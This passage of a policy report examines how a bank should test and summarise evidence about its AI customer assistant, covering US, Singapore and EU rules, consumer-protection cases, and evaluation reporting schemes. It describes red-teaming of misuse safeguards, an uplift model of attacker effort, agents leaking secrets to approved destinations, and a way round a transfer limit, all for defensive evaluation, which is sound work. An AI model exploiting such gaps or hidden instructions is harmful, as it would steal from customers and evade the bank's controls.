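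A model's risk depends partly on its materiality, which combines how much a bank's decisions rely on the model (exposure) with what the model is for (purpose). A bank that judges a model immaterial may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material. A model that affects a large loan portfolio needs much closer examination. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound, accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

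Suppose the bank has a conventional statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default. SR 26-2 divides the model's validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. They might ask whether data from years of low interest rates can support predictions for years of high rates.

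Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 310 did, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, though a recession might. The bank would have to decide whether to adjust the model or rebuild it. Ongoing monitoring checks whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less accurate since its approval.

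All this work should be subject to "effective challenge" by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. An expert who finds a serious error but can't delay the launch lacks that standing. A separate validation department isn't enough by itself, because under SR 26-2 the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure.

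Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank that needs a new fraud model during a wave of thefts could have staff check every account the model flags for freezing.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code, data and method secret. The bank or an outside party should still validate the product, and the bank should understand its design, development data and performance. It is less clear how a bank can assess the conceptual soundness of a model it can't inspect. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, SR 26-2 suggests that comparison with other models may be more practical. Outcomes analysis doesn't require access to the model's workings, so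 it will probably provide most of the evidence for such products.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

### The gap for generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. A bank therefore can't treat its AI assistant as exempt from control, but the footnote doesn't specify which tests to run.

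The guidance may also cover only part of the assistant. The language model is excluded because it is generative. The €500 rule is excluded because the definition of a model omits software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. An input filter that calculates the probability that a message is hostile could arguably count as a model, since it turns data into a quantitative estimate. A bank that followed the guidance strictly might therefore validate the filter but not the language model or the €500 rule, which decide whether money moves.

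In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, doesn't include it, but the list isn't conclusive because it skips number 14, from the week after the April guidance. The list does include guidance on third-party risk that was proposed in September, and the OCC extended the comment period in November. That guidance could affect a bank that buys its model and filters from different companies.

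Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, mainly to gather facts and without prescribing particular practices.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when it announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the term the US government adopted for AI this autumn (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the others (OCC, 2026). Its 16 components include permitted use, human control, testing, vendor risk and independent challenge.

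Under the framework, a system's risk depends mainly on what could happen if it fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, and less on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. An examiner following this approach would check whether the assistant can transfer money before asking which language model it uses.

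Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before launch and after any material change, including what the system is and isn't designed to do, which data it can access, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework distinguishes approval by a person before an action from monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank's check on transfers above €500 is approval. Grading a sample of conversations a week later is neither approval nor monitoring in this sense, because the money has already been transferred.

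Monitoring may also cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An accuracy of 94% measures only average performance. An examiner could reasonably ask for separate evidence about unauthorised transfers, such as tests of the permission layer and a record of every time it failed.

The framework doesn't create requirements for banks either. Morrison Foerster considers it useful mainly as a guide to what examiners may ask. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticized the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves, and that criticism still has some force. Banks supervised by the OCC now have a list of topics, but the framework doesn't set a number of tests or a pass mark. There is a case for leaving those out, because a fixed test would suit some assistants badly and would soon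 be out of date, and the OCC expects to revise even this general framework regularly.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, covers generative AI and other models in the same guidelines. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Under the guidelines, institutions should assign clear responsibility for AI, manage its risks from development to retirement, and match their efforts to the level of risk.

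The guidelines take effect in two steps. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those for controls over the AI life cycle from 7 October 2028. Singapore's banks thus have two years before the expectations closest to testing, those for life cycle controls, apply. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* describes an earlier proposal with a single 12-month transition period.

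CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that someone else developed or operates. If a bank's filter let through a fraudulent request, the vendor's product sheet would be weak evidence. The bank would have to show why it relied on the filter and how it checked that the filter worked.

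MAS guidelines aren't law, and breaking them is not an offence, but how well an institution observes them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. This gives them more weight than SR 26-2, under which US supervisors have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

More detailed advice exists, but it is voluntary. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026) describes two publications from March 2026: an MAS toolkit with case studies from financial institutions, and a handbook on guardrails for generative AI from a committee of Singapore's banking association. According to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agents. The general guidelines already apply to an assistant that moves money,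 but its bank may later get more specific advice.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act is binding law, with fines for companies that break it. Its strictest evidence duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that detects financial fraud. The bank's assistant doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it probably isn't high-risk. It probably would be if the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft. The bank would then have the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the party that develops a system or has it developed, because it assembled the assistant and offers it under its own name.

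Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no minimum figures. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. The article lists several such attacks, including attempts to corrupt the training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. A test with misspelt questions would therefore support a provider's case on robustness, and a test with hostile prompts would support its case on cybersecurity.

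Article 9 requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended use. The bank would not meet this duty if it ran its test, obtained 94% and only then decided that 94% was good enough.

The provider must also keep technical documentation that describes the test procedures, the data and the measures of accuracy and robustness. It must include the test logs and dated reports signed by the people responsible. The instructions for deployers must state the level of accuracy, how the provider measured it and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. For example, if an overdraft system did well on average but badly for applicants with irregular incomes, its instructions would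 need to report its performance for that group as well as the average.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them this year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. A bank that uses a credit model today therefore can't say that the law already requires it to comply with Article 15. The Act's separate duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system does cover ordinary chatbots, and has applied since August 2026.

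One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft for public consultation, on quality management, came out only that October. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal duties it covers. Without such a standard, the provider has to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means and defend the answer. A general certificate for AI management, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't create this presumption.

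For most of the listed uses, including credit assessment, the provider may assess its own system without an outside body, whether or not the standards are ready. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration that the system conforms. Biometric systems, including those for remote identification, need assessment by a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a government) unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

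The EU accepts a bank's own evidence for a system that decides who can borrow, provided the evidence is in the file. Authorities, which for banks will generally mean the national financial supervisor, can ask to see the file later. A company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The possible fine encourages accurate records, but a supervisor may not look at them until after customers have been harmed.

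### Claims made to customers

When a company uses a test result to sell a product, consumer protection law applies to the result. In the United States, advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to tests, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects the company to have at least those tests.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content in independent testing, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

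In its complaint, the FTC attributed the gap largely to the tool's narrow scope. Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Even a genuine high score on essays would not have supported a claim about web pages.

The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. A good test run after an advertisement appeared would therefore not justify the original claim. The company must also keep its evidence, notify eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order doesn't specify a sample size or require an outside tester.

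Texas had brought a similar case in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold software for summarising patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

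By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independently sampled summaries without a severe hallucination to support that rate with 95% confidence. Checking them at five minutes each would take clinicians 25,000 hours. Software could check them faster, but if it missed half the severe errors, the company would need about 600,000 summaries. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". A wrong drug dose would presumably count, but a wrong date of admission might not, and a hospital can't interpret the figure without knowing how the company defined the term.

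For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what any advertised measurement of its generative AI's output means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, Pieces can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also avoid misleading statements about accuracy and testing, and tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

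Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement included no fine, and no court decided whether the number was right. Workado also settled, so neither case produced a ruling on how many tests are enough. The cases do suggest that regulators object to a precise figure when the customer can't see its scope or method.

### The bank's summary under each set of rules

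The bank's summary reads: "Answer accuracy was 94%. Guardrails blocked 496 of 500 adversarial prompts (99.2%). Independent testing confirmed robustness." If the bank were subject to each set of rules in turn, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Rules | Do they cover the assistant? | Would the summary be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Not the language model, though perhaps a filter that scores messages | It breaks no enforceable standard, but omits design, limits and monitoring |
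| OCC framework | Yes | There is no pass mark, but an examiner would probably ask for much more |
| Singapore's guidelines | Yes, in stages from October 2027 | Probably not, because it doesn't show who is responsible or how the bank checked its vendors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if the bank changes its use, for example to assess creditworthiness, and then from December 2027 | No, because the Act requires a full technical file and thresholds set in advance |
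| US law on advertising claims | Only if a company uses the statements to sell something | That depends on the evidence behind them and on what customers would take them to mean |

None of the supervisors would accept the three-sentence summary as evidence in itself. At best, an examiner could use it to decide which records to request. In many cases the bank could still lawfully show it to its executives, since no rule prohibits inadequate internal summaries. The risk arises if the executives rely on it to approve the launch and a supervisor later asks what they knew about the assistant's limits.

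Advertising law is stricter about the wording. If the bank put the summary on its website, "Independent testing confirmed robustness" would be the riskiest sentence, because customers would probably assume an outsider had tested the assistant and found it secure. The bank would need evidence that both were true, so a report from its own validation team would not be enough.

The FTC generally can't bring such a case against a bank, because the law gives that authority to bank supervisors, who can enforce the same ban on deceptive practices. But it can bring one against the company that sold the bank its filter. If that company advertised the 99.2% figure to other banks, it would need evidence that the figure holds for the product and settings it is selling. The bank's 500 prompts would show only how the filter worked as one layer of that bank's assistant.

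## What should an evaluation summary contain?

An evaluation summary should let its readers decide whether to use a system, and on what terms, without reading every test log. The bank's three sentences are too short for that, but a good summary can fit on two pages. Supervisors and laws don't prescribe a form for it. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several reporting schemes, but none specifically for a company's customer assistant.

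### Four reporting schemes

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) derived a reporting format from 52 papers and refined it through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The format covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. Software fills in the cards from public records, flags missing settings and gaps in documentation, and shows who reported each result and whether other sources disagree.

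Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, and developers may have documented some of the missing settings elsewhere. Even so, a buyer who compares two suppliers' published scores usually cannot tell whether the tests were alike.

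The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it expects, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, is written for developers of the most advanced models and comes with a template that turns the steps into questions.

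The July 2026 guide to automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should record which settings they tried and discarded, which provider served the model, and whether its safeguards were on or off and why. They should also report any model output saying that the interaction seems to be a test. The guide does not cover safeguard tests, agents or the interpretation of results.

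In August 2026, NIST published a draft of a broader scheme, AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes it as a method for designing assessments of any kind of AI system (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation sets out its objectives, designs and carries out the measurements, and interprets the results for the decision it faces. NIST invited comments until 6 October, including from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists and business decision-makers.

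In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, risk consultant Marks (2026) welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Before relying on a result, Marks would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose its measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test.

| Scheme | What it covers | What the author discloses | What the bank would have to add |
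|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Purpose, settings, known limitations and who reported the result | Its own unpublished tests, and a verdict |
| UK safeguard principles and template | Safeguards against misuse of advanced models | Requirement, attackers, safeguards, evidence and plan for reassessment | Answer accuracy and harmless requests blocked |
| International network's guide | Automated tests of models | Objective, settings, uncertainty and logs | Attacks, actions through tools, and what the results mean |
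| NIST's draft AI 200-2 | Any AI system in its intended use | Objectives, measurements and their bearing on the decision | Its own choice of tests and pass marks |

All four schemes start with the test's purpose, so an author has to state it before giving a score. None of their published outlines has a place for the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report false positive rates on harmless prompts as well as how easily users can get past the safeguards. It also recommends separate reports for each major way of offering a model, because the safeguards can differ. If the bank switched off transfers on its website but allowed them in its app, it would need results for both.

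### How results become a decision

Executives need more than a list of results to decide whether to launch. In a safety case, a developer argues from the evidence to a stated conclusion by dividing a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their example as one possible way to get from red-team results to a decision.

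The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold, *T*. The developer sets *T* as an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

The safeguard requirement then specifies the attacker and the route to harm. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The safeguards include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

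Next, the developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent the route, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how long each team member spends and how many requests they complete, and grades each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Bans would keep interrupting this test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time for each ban.

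An "uplift model" converts the effort into risk. If *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, then

annual risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards lower *p*(*t*), because attackers need more time to get the same help. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had launched it.

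Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices make an attempt each year. Without safeguards, 20 days' work gives a 10% chance of success, and 50 of the novices would work that long, so about five would succeed. Safeguards add 40 days, so the same 10% chance takes 60 days' work. If five novices would work that long, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5 a year. If 0.2 successes a year would be expected without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.3. The developer multiplies these added successes by the damage from each one and compares the result with *T*.

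The developer launches only if the estimate is below *T*. After launch, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. If the estimate is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a method that defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed *T*. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary and would be too long for a harm that someone could cause in days.

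Much of the argument rests on judgement. The red team's hours are measured, but the case relies on "expert assessment" to show that no other route to harm matters, that the test requests resemble real ones, and that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make them err on the side of caution. They still consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none, and critics can at least see which estimates to dispute.

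### What a bank can use

The bank can state its top claim in euros, for example that the assistant will add no more than €50,000 a year to losses from theft. It can also specify an attacker, such as a thief with a customer's unlocked phone, and have testers measure how much effort a successful attack would take.

The bank's fraud records also give it better data than the developer in the example is likely to have. Suppose its fraud team expects 40 successful thefts a year with the assistant and 25 without it, because some thieves could make the same transfers through the app's ordinary menus. At an average loss of €800, the 15 extra thefts add €12,000 a year. These figures are invented, and a real bank's would be partly guesses, but the added loss would stay below €50,000 even if there were three times as many extra thefts.

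The one-month deadline is too long for the bank, because a transfer takes seconds. The bank needs a rule for immediate action. For example, staff could switch off transfers within 15 minutes if the log shows even one that lacked a required second check.

The safety case covers only misuse, so the bank also needs claims about accuracy and about harmless requests that the guardrails block. An assistant that only gives opening hours would not need a full safety case. A short claim, a test result and a date for the next test would probably be enough.

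### The claim ledger

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, use a simpler device that would fit almost any summary. Their November paper on defences for AI agents includes a "claim ledger", a table of eight claims with the main evidence for each and its limit. Four of the rows, in plainer words, are:

| Claim | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that checks only a request's destination can let a secret through | Agents sent secrets to approved destinations in both main tests and in a 12-run follow-up | The researchers wrote the tasks themselves |
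| Strict isolation also stops useful work | Only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in one test and 12 of 24 in another | Few tasks involved an upload |
| An automated checker can fail without giving a valid verdict | Twelve of 80 runs had checker errors | The researchers investigated by replaying the calls later, without the original responses |
| A rule that tolerates differences in formatting can allow harmless uploads and still stop the observed secret | Both harmless uploads succeeded and both attacks failed | Four runs, one fixed message, and a rule designed after earlier failures |

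An executive who copies a row of the ledger into a presentation will copy the limit along with the claim. Singh and Srinivasa also don't pool results from different tests or count missing results as successes. The ledger complements the evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose, which sets out assumptions before anyone interprets the data.

The bank would have nothing to put in the evidence column for its claim "Independent testing confirmed robustness". Suppose the bank has applied the €500 limit to each day's total, and two outside testers then find in 80 hours that a customer can still move €500 just before midnight and €500 just after. The bank could now claim, "In 80 hours, two testers found one way round the daily limit." The evidence would be the testers' report, and the limit on this claim would be that the testers had only a customer's access.

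### The bank's summary, rewritten

Every figure, date and detail in the summary below is invented. The summary assumes that the bank ran all the tests after introducing the daily limit.

| Item | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The evidence supports a three-month trial with 2,000 customers in which staff check every answer before sending it. It does not yet support sending answers without that check. |
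| Version and configuration | Assistant 1.4, with the model version of 12 October, the filter's strict setting, system prompt 31 and the November price list. App only, in English. |
| Intended use | Answering questions about fees and lost cards, blocking cards, and moving money between a customer's own accounts. No payments to other people, credit decisions or investment advice. |
| Test population | 1,000 questions from pilot customers, which the builders had not seen. The pilot customers were volunteers, and few were over 70. |
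| Accuracy | An LLM judge accepted 94% of the answers. Corrected for the judge's errors, accuracy was 91.5% (95% interval: 87% to 98%). The minimums, set before the test, were 80% with staff checks and 90% without. |
| Attacks missed | 4 of 500 adversarial prompts (0.8%), all from one of 50 attack templates (2% of templates; 95% interval: 0.05% to 10.6%). Two of the four led to harm. With the filters off, 40 of the 500 did. |
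| Harmless messages blocked | 20 of 2,000 ordinary messages (1.0%; 95% interval: 0.6% to 1.5%) and 18 of 300 harmless messages about theft, fraud or debt (6.0%; 95% interval: 3.6% to 9.3%). |
| Attacker assumptions | The 500 prompts were a fixed list. Two testers also spent 80 hours adapting attacks through the app. They could not see the system prompt or the filter's scores. |
| Known failures | Customers can move €1,000 around midnight without a second check. One attack template can reveal another customer's balance. The assistant got 9 of 60 overdraft questions wrong. |
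| Tests not done | Voice messages, other languages, conversations longer than 20 messages, and instructions hidden in payment references. The assistant cannot read payment references during the trial. |
| Who tested and who paid | The bank's validation team ran the accuracy and filter tests. A security firm supplied the two testers for a fixed fee from the bank, chose their attacks and reported to the board's risk committee. |
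| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or earlier if the model, filters, system prompt, tools or price list change. Staff will switch off transfers within 15 minutes if one bypasses a required check. |
| Residual risk | An estimated €12,000 a year in added theft if all customers used the assistant, against a limit of €50,000, plus wrong answers and leaked balances that staff overlook. The head of retail banking accepted this risk for the trial on 1 December 2026. |

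The original summary would have encouraged the executives to launch, but the same headline results now support only a trial because the accuracy interval extends below the 90% minimum.

The attack result is also weaker than it looked. Counting by template puts the upper end of the interval at 10.6%, compared with 2.0% for 500 independent prompts.

The bank can use the 1.0% rate for harmless messages to estimate roughly how many complaints to expect. The 6.0% rate shows that the filter is much more likely to block harmless messages from people who have just lost a card, and the bank may want to fix that before it expands the trial.

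Executives can also act on the known failures. For example, a limit on the total in any 24-hour period would close the midnight gap, and an executive who reads about the gap might well ask for that limit before the trial starts. The list of tests not done is just as useful, but authors can easily forget it because those tests have no results to report.

### Keeping the form short

Long forms can defeat their purpose. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists demand a lot of attention and duplicate work, and that few evaluators have adopted this kind of documentation. Marks, who has spent much of a career on technology risk assessments, warns that completing the process can become almost as important as understanding its purpose. By the bank's tenth AI project, staff might be copying "Tests not done: none" from one form to the next without checking it.

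Software can fill in version numbers, settings and test counts, so people need to write only the parts that require judgement, mainly the conclusion, known failures and residual risk. Evaluation Cards also offers two views of the same record. The default view describes in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. The research view adds the technical settings. The bank could similarly give executives the two-page summary and link each line to the records behind it.

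The bank can check whether the summaries still affect decisions. If none has delayed or restricted a launch in a year, the teams may be fixing every fault beforehand, or the executives may be approving summaries without reading them. Asking an executive to name the main known failure of a recent project would help show which.

### What to publish, share in confidence or keep internal

A detailed summary can also help attackers. A thief who read the bank's description of the midnight gap, for example, would know how to exploit it. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers need not share sensitive details with everyone involved. It recommends that they give their justification to relevant outsiders for criticism, and sees value in publishing a version that may leave some details out.

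Too much secrecy would prevent outsiders from judging the tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information. Without such documents, the public has little basis for judging what a company has shown by taking part.

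Error rates are generally less sensitive than methods. A miss rate of 0.8% gives a thief almost no help in finding the prompts that work, but a list of untested channels suggests where to start. The bank could divide the material like this:

| Who sees it | What they see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Intended use, version, languages, accuracy with its interval, harmless messages blocked, who tested and paid, and the expiry date | Customers can judge how far to rely on the assistant, and attackers learn little |
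| Supervisors, outside assessors and business partners, in confidence | Miss rates by type of attack, testers' access and hours, known failures with repair dates, and tests not done | They can challenge the bank's conclusion without exposing the gaps to everyone |
| Bank staff who need it, and assessors for a limited time | Working attack prompts, filter thresholds, the system prompt and unused test questions | Attackers could reuse the first three, and builders could fit the assistant to the questions |

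The board's risk committee and the executives who approve the launch need the material in the first two rows, including the known failures. A supplier could divide its evidence the same way, which would give buyers more than most agent vendors now publish.

The public version should state that the bank has withheld some results and why, so that readers don't mistake an omission for a clean result. The bank can publish more once it has fixed a fault and confirmed that the fix works. Until it closes the midnight gap, it could keep the method secret and promise to refund any customer who loses money through the assistant.
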